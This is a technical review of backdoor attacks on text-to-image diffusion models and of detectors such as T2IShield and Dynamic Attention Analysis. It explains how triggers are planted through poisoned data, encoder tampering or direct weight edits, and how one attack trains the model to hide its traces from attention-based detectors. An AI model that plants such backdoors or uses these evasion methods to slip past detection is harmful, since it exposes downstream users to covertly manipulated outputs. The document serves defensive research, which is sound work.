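# Detecting backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models through attention patterns and trigger inversion

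## Backdoors in text-to-image models and what a defender can inspect

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Backdoor research has mostly used Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models that first appeared in 2022. Few users can afford to train such a model, so they download one, or a component of one, from a sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. They usually have no way of knowing what happened to it before they downloaded it.

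A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a particular pattern (the trigger), in which case it produces content that the attacker chose in advance (the target). *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) presented the first backdoor attack on text-to-image models and warned that such attacks could make a model generate pornographic or violent images, or quietly bias its images against particular groups. A malicious prompt-writing tool could insert the trigger without the user's knowledge. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes how adding a trigger to an innocent-looking sentence can get a pornographic image past a content filter. It also describes a benign use, in which a company plants a backdoor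 in its own model as a watermark.

### How a prompt becomes an image

Stable Diffusion passes a prompt through a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder. The text encoder in the versions tested comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a marker at each end, pads the sequence to 77 tokens and produces one vector per token. Each vector also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector for the closing marker, called the end-of-text (EOS) token, serves as a summary of the whole prompt.

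The denoising network is a U-Net. It never handles the picture at full size, but works on a latent, a smaller grid of numbers from which the decoder can rebuild the picture; hence the name "latent diffusion model". During training, developers take the latent of a real image, mix in Gaussian noise ε, and give the U-Net the noisy latent z_t, the noise level t and the caption's vectors c. The U-Net learns to predict the noise by minimizing the average of

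‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖²

where ε_θ is its prediction. To generate an image, the software runs this in reverse. It draws a latent of pure noise, and at each denoising step it subtracts part of the noise that the U-Net predicts. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, put the usual number of steps at 50 or 100. The software also amplifies the prompt's pull. It computes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

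ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅))

Here ∅ is an empty prompt and s ≥ 1 is the guidance scale. Guidance amplifies a trigger in the prompt as much as everything else in c.

The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each layer builds a query matrix Q from the image features, with one row for each position in the latent. From the text vectors it builds a key matrix K and a value matrix V, with one row for each token. It then computes

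M = softmax(QK^T/√d)

and passes on the product MV. The number d is the length of a query or key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the entry in row i and column j of M is the share of attention that image position i gives to token j.

A token's cross-attention map is the column for that token, laid out as a grid in the shape of the image. Large values mark the regions the token influences at that denoising step. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example prompt "blonde man with glass near beach", which yields one map per token, each aligned with the meaning of its word. The paper uses 16 by 16 maps, and each denoising step produces a full set. A defender can average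 the maps over all the steps or track how they change.

The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so a token that takes more of a region leaves less for the others. Zhai, Pu and colleagues drew the attention maps of the triggers in their own backdoored models. When the target was a small picture pasted into the corner of the image, the trigger's attention fell on that corner. When the target was a cat in place of a dog, it gathered on the nose, whiskers and ears, and when the target was a change of style, it spread over the whole image. Triggers therefore leave traces in the maps, but the traces vary with the target, so a defender who does not know the target cannot tell which pattern to look for.

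### Text triggers, noise triggers and targets

In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) say that an attacker wants a backdoored model to perform as well as an untouched model on clean inputs and to reliably produce the target on triggered inputs. They also distinguish triggers in the text that conditions the image from triggers in the noise from which generation starts.

A text trigger can be a character, a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or even a meaning. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes triggers that combine a subject, an action, an object and a scene. These triggers keep the same meaning across paraphrases and switches between active and passive voice, so no list of forbidden strings could cover them.

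A noise trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to the starting noise, such as the small white box in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025). Ordinary generation starts from noise drawn from N(0, β²I), which has mean zero and a spread set by β. With a noise trigger, it starts from N(r, β²I), where the shift r contains the pattern.

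A defender can measure that shift, which is the main reason the two kinds of trigger need different defenses. Text triggers leave the starting noise unchanged, so a detector built to spot unusual noise misses them, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *T2IShield*. Likewise, a detector that looks for an odd token in the prompt misses a trigger in the noise. An optimizer can reconstruct a noise trigger by adjusting continuous values a little at a time, but text consists of discrete tokens, and CLIP's vocabulary of roughly 49,000 allows more than two billion two-token triggers.

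Backdoor targets also vary. Struppek and colleagues distinguish targets that replace the whole image regardless of the prompt from targets that change only one attribute. Zhai, Pu and colleagues built backdoors that insert a fixed patch, swap one object for another or impose a style. Attackers have much less choice with an image classifier, which can only output one of a fixed set of labels. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, makes this comparison and adds that diffusion models also have more kinds of input and more components to attack.

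Many older defenses, designed for classifiers, assume that the trigger dominates, so the output stays the same whatever else in the input changes. Zhai, Li and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for partial targets, where the backdoor alters only a patch, an object or a style and the rest of the picture still follows the prompt.

### Five attacks that recur in the tests

Most of the detectors in the sections that follow faced some or all of the same five attacks.

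Struppek and colleagues' Rickrolling attack alters the text encoder. Its usual trigger is a look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one, but an emoji or a word also works.

VillanDiffusion also covers noise triggers, but in text-to-image tests the name refers to its word-triggered version. That version puts the backdoor into a LoRA, a small file of weight changes that adapts a base model, and leaves the text encoder unchanged.

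BadT2I, from Zhai, Pu and colleagues, poisons the training data so that the denoising network learns to link the trigger to the target. The trigger is an invisible zero-width character or a common phrase.

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) inserts a backdoor without training by directly editing the cross-attention weights in the U-Net. The edit changes 2.2% of the model's parameters and takes less than a second. The trigger is a short phrase such as "beautiful cat".

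IBA, the most recent of the five, uses sentence structure as its trigger and alters the text encoder. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also train the encoder to keep the attention maps of triggered prompts close to those of clean ones, which weakens detectors that rely on the maps. Other papers call the attack "Trigger without Trace" or TwT.

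In one published pair of prompts for IBA, "The child drew on big paper at table" is clean and "The child at table drew on big paper" is triggered. Both prompts contain the same words in a different order, so no single token is the trigger, and a defense that checks tokens one at a time is at a disadvantage.

A defender needs to inspect both the text encoder and the U-Net's weights, because VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit leave the text encoder unaltered, while Rickrolling and IBA leave the U-Net unaltered. A poisoned encoder can also compromise other systems that reuse it. When Struppek and colleagues put an encoder containing 32 backdoors, unchanged, into an image search system, the triggers retrieved images close to the attacker's targets.

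### What the defender wants to know, and what is available

A defender may have any of three questions. Is this prompt triggered? Is this model backdoored? What is the trigger?

Input-level detection checks whether a prompt contains a backdoor trigger. It works like a firewall in front of a running model, and Zhai, Li and colleagues consider it the best fit for people who download models and have little computing power. It cannot detect a backdoor until a triggered prompt arrives.

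Model-level detection means deciding whether a model or a LoRA is backdoored without having a triggered prompt. One method, trigger inversion, reconstructs the trigger by optimization. Zhai, Li and colleagues regard defenses at this level as still difficult for text-to-image models because the space of possible texts is so large and the model has several interacting modules. Cleaning the training data or changing the training procedure is another option, but it doesn't help someone who downloads the trained weights.

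Knowing the trigger can make a backdoor easier to remove, as an experiment with BadT2I showed. Zhai, Pu and colleagues further trained a model with a patch backdoor on ordinary data, as a user might do to adapt it, and the backdoor still worked after 10,000 steps. They then repeated the training with the trigger inserted at the start of some captions, where the attacker had put it, alongside normal images. This quickly removed the backdoor. Inserting the trigger at random positions weakened the backdoor only gradually, so it also helps to know where the trigger goes.

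How much a defender can inspect depends on their access to the model. Anyone who has downloaded a model has white-box access, meaning they have its weights and can record every intermediate signal, including the text vectors, the activity of the U-Net's layers, the cross-attention maps and the noise prediction at each step. They can also change any of these signals and observe the effect. A defender with black-box access, such as a customer of a hosted service, can only submit prompts and look at the resulting images.

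Published methods differ in how much they rely on knowledge of the attack, more than their descriptions suggest. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the defender has white-box access but knows nothing of the trigger, the target or the poisoning method, and has only a small set of clean prompts, 1,000 in the paper, to fit the detector. T2IShield also assumes that the defender does not know whether the model contains a backdoor, but it sets its detection threshold by comparing 3,000 clean prompts with 3,000 triggered ones, produced with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. *Dynamic Attention Analysis*, by largely the same team, trains six backdoors for each of five attacks, sets the detector's parameters on four of the six and tests it on the other two, so the test uses new triggers but the same attack methods.

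A defender can have examples of earlier attacks and still not know the trigger in the model being inspected. A defender who relies on those examples assumes that the next attack will resemble them, which is not guaranteed when both the trigger and the target are unknown.

### How to read the scores

Most detectors give each prompt a suspicion score and flag the prompt if the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a detector flags any prompt that scores 7 or more. Five triggered prompts score 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five clean ones score 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

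It catches three of the five triggered prompts, so its true positive rate, also called recall, is 60%. It wrongly flags one of the five clean prompts, a false positive rate of 20%. Three of its four alarms are correct, which gives a precision of 75%. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%

AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the triggered prompt scores higher in 21 of the 25 such pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Random guessing gives 50%. A result well below 50% means that the detector tends to rank clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones.

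A detector can have a high AUROC and a very low F1. If the detector in the example flagged only scores above 10, it would catch nothing and its F1 would drop to zero, while its AUROC would stay at 84%. *Dynamic Attention Analysis* reports a similar result for one of T2IShield's detectors, which had an AUROC of 94.12% and an F1 of 0.71% on IBA prompts with a fixed threshold. A high AUROC therefore shows that a usable threshold exists for an attack, but a defender who has never seen the attack may have no way to find it.

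F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are triggered, which is much higher in test sets than it presumably would be in real use. Wang and colleagues used 6,500 triggered and 6,500 clean prompts in *Dynamic Attention Analysis*, and Li and colleagues also triggered half of theirs. If the detector in the example received 1,000 prompts, ten of them triggered, it would catch about six and raise 198 false alarms. Its F1 would fall from 67% to under 6% with no change to the detector or its threshold. For anyone running a service, the false positive rate is therefore the first number to look at.

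Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target, so it measures the attack rather than the detector. If four of the five triggered prompts in the example produced the target, the rate would be 80%. Some detection tests would count only those four. Wang and colleagues, for instance, removed triggered prompts whose images failed to show the target, so their detection scores apply only to triggers that worked.

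Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on a judgment of whether an image shows the target. Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to make that judgment for BadT2I, and reported success rates of up to 98.8% for a patch but at most 73% for a swapped object. Struppek and colleagues thought a single success rate described their attack poorly and mainly measured similarity to the target instead. In a side-by-side test by Zhang and colleagues, the success rates were 99.5% for VillanDiffusion, 97.5% for IBA, 97.25% for Rickrolling, 75.75% for EvilEdit and 65.5% for BadT2I. Wang and colleagues, who introduced EvilEdit, had reported success rates of up to 100%.

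## Attention maps that become too alike

A defender who does not know a backdoor's target cannot predict where the trigger's attention should fall. T2IShield, one of the earliest detectors for backdoored prompts, avoids this problem by comparing the attention maps within a prompt with one another. Its developers, Wang and colleagues, plotted the average map of each word in "blonde man with glasses near beach". The maps differed from word to word in the clean prompt, but when the prompt also contained a Rickrolling trigger or the VillanDiffusion trigger "latte", the other words' maps came to resemble the trigger's. Wang and colleagues call this the "Assimilation Phenomenon".

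The effect was stronger with Rickrolling, where the other maps matched the trigger's in both shape and strength. With VillanDiffusion, the shapes matched, but some words still drew a stronger response than others, much as in a clean prompt.

### Why the maps converge

T2IShield builds on the intuition that a trigger can produce one specific image only by suppressing the other tokens. Suppose the target is a fixed picture of a cat. If a user types the trigger along with "blonde man with glasses near beach", the model must still produce the cat, with no man, glasses or beach. The other words must therefore lose their usual influence on the image, and they lose their distinct attention maps as a result.

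The same team later looked for the mechanism inside the text encoder. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike the encoder's token vectors are within a prompt by averaging the cosine similarity of every pair. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The team compared 375 clean prompts with 375 triggered ones on CLIP and two related encoders. The average was typically around 0.8 for triggered prompts and lower for clean ones.

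They attribute this to self-attention, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. As in cross-attention, each output is a weighted sum of value vectors, but here the tokens attend to one another. In a clean prompt, most of the weight goes to the marker that opens the prompt. In "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" was the trigger, most of it went to "zzzz" instead. During backdoor training, this shift and the rise in similarity happened at almost the same time, although this shows only a correlation.

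The tokens share a common focus either way, but the shift matters in the paper's proof because the proof assumes that the opening marker has a short value vector compared with the other tokens, whereas the trigger does not. For example, suppose two tokens each put 90% of their attention on a shared token and 10% on themselves, and the three value vectors are perpendicular. If all three vectors are equally long, the two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the shared vector is only a tenth as long as the others, the similarity drops to 0.45. Clean prompts resemble the second case, so their tokens keep their differences.

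Two tokens with nearly the same vector have nearly the same key in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. They therefore get nearly the same share of attention at every image position, so their attention maps are similar.

This account fits Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder, but it cannot fully explain VillanDiffusion, which leaves the encoder unchanged. In VillanDiffusion, the altered U-Net weights must produce the effect, which may be why the maps still differ in strength. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the weights do this.

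### Why changing one object need not do this

A backdoor that only turns a dog into a cat doesn't need to suppress the rest of the prompt. If the user asks for a dog sitting on a sofa, the attacker wants a cat sitting on that sofa, so "sitting" and "sofa" should still affect the image as usual, and their attention maps can stay the same.

The evidence for assimilation is mostly consistent. *BackdoorDM* shows clear assimilation for VillanDiffusion with a fixed image as its target, but not for EvilEdit with an object swap, where the maps remained distinguishable. The benchmark attributes this to the precision of the object swap, which it says has little influence on the other descriptions. For these attacks, it suggests looking for a mismatch between a word and what its map covers, such as a map for "dog" that lies over a cat. To use this clue, a defender would need some way to recognize what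 is in the picture.

*BackdoorDM* also measured how much of the prompt's other content is preserved when a trigger is present. GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about everything the backdoor was not supposed to change, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. All the backdoors in this test were meant to replace a dog with a cat. EvilEdit preserved 85% of the other content and BadT2I 82%, but Rickrolling preserved only 5.5% because its target was the whole prompt "A photo of a cat". Assimilation therefore depends on how much of the prompt the trigger overrides, which can be hard to predict from the attacker's nominal target.

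Overriding the prompt does not guarantee assimilation either. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports assimilation for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion but not for a backdoor made with Textual Inversion, a technique that teaches a model a new concept by learning a vector for a word or phrase. That backdoor's trigger, "beautiful car", produced a chow chow, a breed of dog. In *BackdoorDM*'s test, a Textual Inversion backdoor preserved only 30% of the prompt's other content, far less than EvilEdit did. The two papers used different triggers and targets, so the comparison is loose, but it is evidence against the simple rule that the maps converge whenever the rest of the prompt disappears.

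### FTT: measuring the distance from the average map

T2IShield contains two detectors. The simpler one, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT), reduces the maps to a single number.

It starts by recording every token's cross-attention map at each of 50 denoising steps and averaging over the steps. For token i, this gives

M⁽ⁱ⁾ = (1/50) Σ_t M_t⁽ⁱ⁾

A prompt with L tokens now has L maps. FTT averages these as well, cell by cell, to get a mean map M̄. It then measures how far each token's map lies from the mean map, using the Frobenius norm: subtract one map from the other, square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root. The score is the average of these distances:

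F = (1/L) Σ_i ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖_F

A low score means that the maps are alike. FTT flags a prompt if F is below 2.5.

In a clean prompt with two tokens and 2-by-2 maps, one token might attend to the top left and the other to the bottom right. The maps are then diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), where diag lists the diagonal entries and the others are zero. The mean map is diag(0.5, 0.5). Each map differs from it by 0.5 in two cells, so each distance is √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71, and F is 0.71. If a trigger drew the maps together, they might become diag(0.6, 0.4) and diag(0.4, 0.6). The mean map is the same, but the differences are now only 0.1, so F falls to √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14.

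Both scores are far below the threshold of 2.5 because the distance grows with the number of cells. If each cell became a block of 8 by 8 cells, making the maps 16 by 16, both scores would be eight times as large, about 5.7 for the clean prompt and 1.1 for the other, and the threshold would separate them. A defender who records maps at another resolution therefore cannot reuse the 2.5 threshold.

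FTT also counts differences in strength as distance. The maps diag(0.8, 0.8) and diag(0.2, 0.2) have the same shape, but they score 0.42, three times as much as the assimilated pair above. This is a problem when detecting VillanDiffusion backdoors, whose triggers leave the other words' maps with similar shapes but unequal strengths.

### CDA: learning what a triggered prompt looks like

The other detector, Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA), uses the same time-averaged maps but keeps more of their information. It processes them in four stages.

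CDA first flattens each map into a list of numbers, 256 for a 16 by 16 map. Most of these numbers are close to zero, so CDA applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. It keeps 20 directions and represents each token as a list of 20 numbers, S_i.

Next it computes the covariance matrix of those lists:

C = (1/(L−1)) Σ_i (S_i − S̄)(S_i − S̄)ᵀ

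where S̄ is their mean. This is a 20 by 20 table whatever the length of the prompt. The entries on its diagonal measure how much the tokens differ along each component, and their sum is close to what FTT measures, an overall spread around the mean. The other entries record which differences go together. Two prompts can have the same overall spread but arrange it differently, and only CDA can tell them apart.

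The third stage takes the matrix logarithm. Covariance matrices form a curved space, where a classifier with a straight boundary works poorly, and the logarithm maps them to a flat one. CDA decomposes C into UΣUᵀ, where Σ holds the eigenvalues (the amounts of spread along independent directions), and replaces each eigenvalue with its logarithm. Eigenvalues of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 become −4.6, −2.3 and 0, so a tenfold change produces the same difference at any scale. A prompt of 20 tokens or fewer cannot have spread along all 20 directions, so some eigenvalues are zero. Zero has no logarithm, so short prompts need some numerical correction.

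Finally, linear discriminant analysis combines the matrix entries into a single score. The score is the weighted sum that best separates clean from triggered prompts, relative to the spread within each group. Finding the weights requires prompts already labeled as clean or triggered.

CDA is therefore a supervised classifier, and a defender cannot build it as published without examples of working backdoors. FTT also depends on such examples, though less. Wang and colleagues describe it as needing no training, but they chose the threshold of 2.5 because it gave the best average F1 over the two attacks. A defender with only clean prompts could instead set the threshold so that, for instance, 5% of clean prompts fall below it. That would fix the false positive rate in advance, but the detection rate would still be unknown.

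### How well the two detectors did

Wang and colleagues tested both detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They planted eight backdoors with Rickrolling and eight with VillanDiffusion, and took their clean prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users. For fitting, they used 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 triggered prompts that covered half of the backdoors. The test set had another 3,000 of each, and its backdoors used the same attack methods but new triggers and targets.

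The table gives the average results from the published version of the paper, except for the last column, which is calculated from the precision and recall. This assumes that the test for each attack contained equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, as the test set did overall.

| Detector | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% | about 8% |
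| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% | about 49% |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% | about 3% |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% | about 23% |

CDA averages an F1 of 88.9% over the two attacks, compared with 86.5% for FTT. CDA does better than FTT on VillanDiffusion but worse on Rickrolling, because it misses about one in seven of Rickrolling's triggered prompts.

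The false positive rates are more worrying than the F1 scores suggest. On the VillanDiffusion models, FTT apparently flagged about half of all clean prompts. The threshold was 2.5 for both attacks, so clean prompts must have scored lower on these models than on the Rickrolling ones, possibly because the VillanDiffusion models were further trained on captioned photographs of celebrity faces, which could have changed the maps of ordinary prompts too. The difference suggests that a threshold that works on one model can raise far more false alarms on another.

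In an appendix, Wang and colleagues fitted each detector on one attack and tested it on the other, which is closer to a defender's real position. CDA lost much of its advantage over the cruder FTT score. When fitted on Rickrolling, CDA reached an F1 of 79.0% on VillanDiffusion, against 77.5% for FTT. When fitted on VillanDiffusion, it reached 79.7% on Rickrolling, against 94.7% for FTT. The extra detail that CDA learns is partly specific to the attack it was fitted on.

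When the threshold came from Rickrolling alone, FTT's F1 on VillanDiffusion barely changed, from 78.0% to 77.5%, but recall fell from 95.8% to 71.0% and precision rose from 66.1% to 86.4%. Again assuming equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, the false positive rate fell from about 49% to about 11%. Someone running a service would probably prefer the stricter threshold, even though it misses more than a quarter of the triggered prompts.

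Wang and colleagues call these results promising, which is fair for transfer between the two attacks. But both attacks produce assimilation, so the test could not show whether detection would work on a backdoor that doesn't. In a later test by the same team, FTT had an F1 of 96.9% on Rickrolling and 7.8% on EvilEdit.

Both detectors run quickly once the attention maps are available. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, FTT took 9.4 milliseconds per prompt and CDA took 11.7. These figures exclude the time needed to produce the maps, which requires all 50 denoising steps. Wang and colleagues timed the whole process on an older RTX 3080, where generating an image took 14.0 seconds. Detection therefore adds almost no time for a user who wanted the image anyway, but the defender can withhold a suspicious image only after the model has done all the work of generating it.

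### Finding the trigger in a flagged prompt

Once T2IShield has flagged a prompt, it searches for the trigger by splitting the prompt in half. Only the half that contains the trigger should still produce the target. The search generates an image from the first half and compares it with the image from the full prompt. If the two are similar enough, it continues with the first half. Otherwise it generates an image from the second half and makes the same comparison. It repeats this until a single token remains.

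Suppose a prompt has eight tokens, the sixth is "latte", and the target is a picture of a cat. Tokens 1 to 4 do not produce the cat, but tokens 5 to 8 do, and so do tokens 5 and 6. Token 5 alone does not produce it and token 6 does, so the search returns "latte" after generating five images. The search also serves as a second check on the detector, because it stops and treats the prompt as a false alarm if neither half gives a similar image.

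Wang and colleagues tested two image encoders for judging similarity, CLIP and DINOv2, at five thresholds on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. CLIP did better at every threshold, perhaps because Stable Diffusion's own text encoder is also CLIP. CLIP's best F1 score was 86.4%, at a similarity threshold of 0.85.

The search took an average of 39.4 seconds per prompt on the RTX 3080, so the authors considered it too slow to use as a detector on its own. They argue that the total computing time stays low because only flagged prompts reach this stage, but that depends on the false positive rate. At 8%, a thousand clean prompts would lead to about 80 searches, which take a little under an hour. At 49%, they would lead to about 490 searches, which take more than five hours.

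The method also assumes that half of the prompt can still produce the target. This is reasonable for the triggers in the test, which were single tokens that replaced the whole image. But the cut may split a phrase such as "beautiful cat", and a search that ends with one token cannot return a two-word trigger anyway. With IBA, the trigger is the structure of the sentence, and neither half has that structure. If a trigger only swaps an object, the rest of the image depends on words that the cut removes. The half with the trigger may then produce a picture quite unlike the original, and the search would classify a real backdoor as a false alarm. Half of a clean prompt may also contain its main subject and produce a similar picture without any trigger, in which case the search would wrongly report a backdoor.

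After locating a trigger, a defender can try to remove it by editing the model to treat the trigger like an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues tested two existing editing methods on 16 triggers. Refact, which edits the text encoder, cut the average attack success rate from 97% to 1% and brought the images much closer to those from clean prompts. UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights, cut the rate to 20% but damaged the images. *BackdoorDM* tested the removal step on five backdoors that replaced a dog with a cat. The step stopped the attacks, but accuracy on clean prompts fell from between 71% and 84% to zero.

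## How attention and other internal signals change during denoising

T2IShield averages each token's attention map over all 50 denoising steps, which discards the order in which attention moves around the image. Three later detectors track how internal signals change from step to step. Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA) tracks the attention maps, Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL) tracks the maps together with the latent and the predicted noise, and Backdoor Sentinel tracks only the predicted noise. DAA uses triggered prompts to set its thresholds, while NDDL and Backdoor Sentinel need only clean ones.

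### The EOS token falls behind

DAA comes from the team that built T2IShield. Wang and colleagues noticed that in triggered prompts, attention to the EOS token changes more slowly than attention to the other tokens. They attribute this to the EOS token's role as a summary of the prompt. With a clean prompt, attention gradually moves from the EOS token to the important words. A trigger forces the model toward a learned pattern, so attention spreads to the other words more slowly. This explanation is an intuition, because the experiments measure the lag but not its cause.

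If M_i^t is the attention map of token i at step t, its evolve rate is the difference between one map and the next:

ΔM_i^t = M_i^(t+1) − M_i^t

The EOS token is the last of the prompt's L tokens. Its relative evolve rate (RER) is its own change minus the average change of the others:

RER^t = ΔM_L^t − (1/(L−1)) Σ_{i<L} ΔM_i^t

The result is a grid the size of an attention map. Wang and colleagues averaged these grids over 1,500 clean prompts and 1,500 Rickrolling prompts, then plotted them in two dimensions using PCA. The points for clean prompts were far apart from one step to the next, while those for triggered prompts were clustered together.

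In an invented example, a clean prompt has three tokens, "dog", "sofa" and EOS, and each attention map has 2 by 2 cells. At one step, EOS has 0.6 of the attention in every cell and each word has 0.2. At the next step, EOS falls to 0.4 in every cell, "dog" rises to 0.4 in the two left cells, and "sofa" rises to 0.4 in the two right cells. In each cell, EOS changes by −0.2 and the words by an average of +0.1, so the relative evolve rate is −0.3.

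With a trigger in place of "sofa" and the same starting values, EOS has 0.55 everywhere at the next step, "dog" has 0.1 and the trigger has 0.35. EOS changed by only −0.05 and the other two by an average of +0.025, so the relative evolve rate is −0.075. Most of the attention that moved went from "dog" to the trigger.

### From maps to a score

The simpler version of the detector, DAA-I, treats the maps as independent ("I" stands for this). It reduces each change to its size, using the Frobenius norm, and adds up the EOS token's lead or lag over a few early steps:

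D_i^t = ‖M_i^(t+1) − M_i^t‖_F

DAA-I = Σ_{t=3}^{5} [D_L^t − (1/(L−1)) Σ_{i<L} D_i^t]

In the clean example, the size of the change is 0.40 for EOS and about 0.28 for each word, a difference of 0.12. In the triggered example, it is 0.10 for EOS, 0.20 for "dog" and 0.30 for the trigger, so EOS is 0.15 below the average of the other two. If these differences were the same at all three steps, the scores would be about 0.35 for the clean example and −0.45 for the triggered one.

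DAA-I flags a prompt that scores 0.00048 or less. This threshold is close to zero, so a flagged prompt is essentially one whose EOS token changes more slowly than the average token. In the team's data, most triggered prompts scored below zero and most clean prompts scored above it.

DAA-S, the more elaborate version, also takes account of how the maps relate to one another. At each step, it treats the tokens' maps as the nodes of a graph and connects every pair with a weight

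W_ij = (d_max − d_ij) / (d_max − d_min)

where d_ij is the Frobenius distance between the two maps, and d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest distances in the graph. Distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would give weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Each token also has a state, a single number x_i that follows the differential equation

dx_i/dt = γ_i x_i + c Σ_j W_ij (x_j − x_i)

The first term shrinks the state toward zero because γ_i is negative. The second term pulls it toward the states of tokens with similar maps. Wang and colleagues set γ to −10 for the EOS token and −1 for the others, and set the coupling strength c to 1. They solve the equation numerically and use the change in x_i in place of D_i. DAA-S adds up the differences from step 1 to step 6 and flags a prompt that scores 0.0015 or less.

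The paper proves that this system is stable. The argument tracks the sum of squared states, V = Σ x_i², which changes at the rate

dV/dt = 2 Σ_i γ_i x_i² − 2c Σ_{i<j} W_ij (x_i − x_j)²

Neither term can be positive, and the first is negative unless every state is zero, so V always shrinks. This proof guarantees that the equation is stable, but it applies equally to clean and triggered prompts, so it gives no reason to expect good detection.

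The maps affect the equation only through the weights, which don't change if every distance doubles. DAA-S therefore depends on which maps are relatively close, whereas T2IShield's FTT depends on how close the maps are overall.

### What the added machinery buys

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with all five of the recurring attacks.

| Attack | AUROC, DAA-I | AUROC, DAA-S | F1, DAA-I | F1, DAA-S |
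|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 98.1% | 99.8% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.2% | 99.5% | 95.2% | 96.5% |
| IBA | 95.1% | 97.5% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| EvilEdit | 78.1% | 80.2% | 75.3% | 74.8% |
| BadT2I | 60.4% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 60.5% |
| Average | 86.2% | 87.7% | 74.6% | 79.5% |

The graph and the differential equation add 1.5 points of AUROC on average, but this gain depends on the settings. With c at 10 instead of 1, the average for DAA-S falls to 84.8%, below that of DAA-I. With the 1-norm instead of the Frobenius norm as the distance between maps, it falls to 83.4%. Wang and colleagues chose these settings by comparing averages, and the best averages are identical to those in the main results. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing the best setting after seeing the test scores. The gain in F1 is larger, at almost five points, and comes mostly from IBA and BadT2I.

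Both versions finish early in the denoising process, taking 0.32 and 0.41 seconds per prompt on an RTX 4090. Unlike with T2IShield, a defender can therefore stop a suspicious prompt before the model finishes the image.

The scores are much better for some attacks than others, and the difference appears to depend on the backdoor's target. The Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and IBA backdoors in this test replaced the whole image, while the EvilEdit and BadT2I backdoors swapped one object for another, such as a zebra for a dog or a motorbike for a bike. Tracking the maps over time therefore does not fully solve T2IShield's problem with object swaps. BadT2I's swaps were mostly between similar things, which may be why it was the hardest to detect.

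On BadT2I, DAA-S has an AUROC of 61%, which is not far above chance. Its F1 of 60.5% is lower than the 66.7% that flagging every prompt in a balanced test would give. On IBA, the ranking is excellent but the F1 is only 66.7%, which suggests that a threshold chosen to suit all five attacks is poorly suited to IBA.

In a December 2025 revision that covers six attacks, Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 86.3% and an average F1 of 79.3%, so the overall results hardly changed from the earlier version.

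### How much DAA depends on its training examples

The EOS token carries the signal. When Wang and colleagues used the prompt's start token instead, the average AUROC fell to 66.9% for DAA-I and 64.3% for DAA-S. Averaging the changes of all tokens gave 63.7% for DAA-I and 68.2% for DAA-S.

The choice of steps matters too, especially for DAA-S. On the training prompts, its F1 was 83.5% with the chosen steps, but fell below 1% when the sum started at step 3 instead of step 1 and covered at least four steps. DAA-I stayed between about 80% and 83% when starting at step 3. The drop in DAA-S could mean that the threshold no longer fitted rather than that the signal had vanished, but either way the defender has to choose the steps more carefully than with DAA-I.

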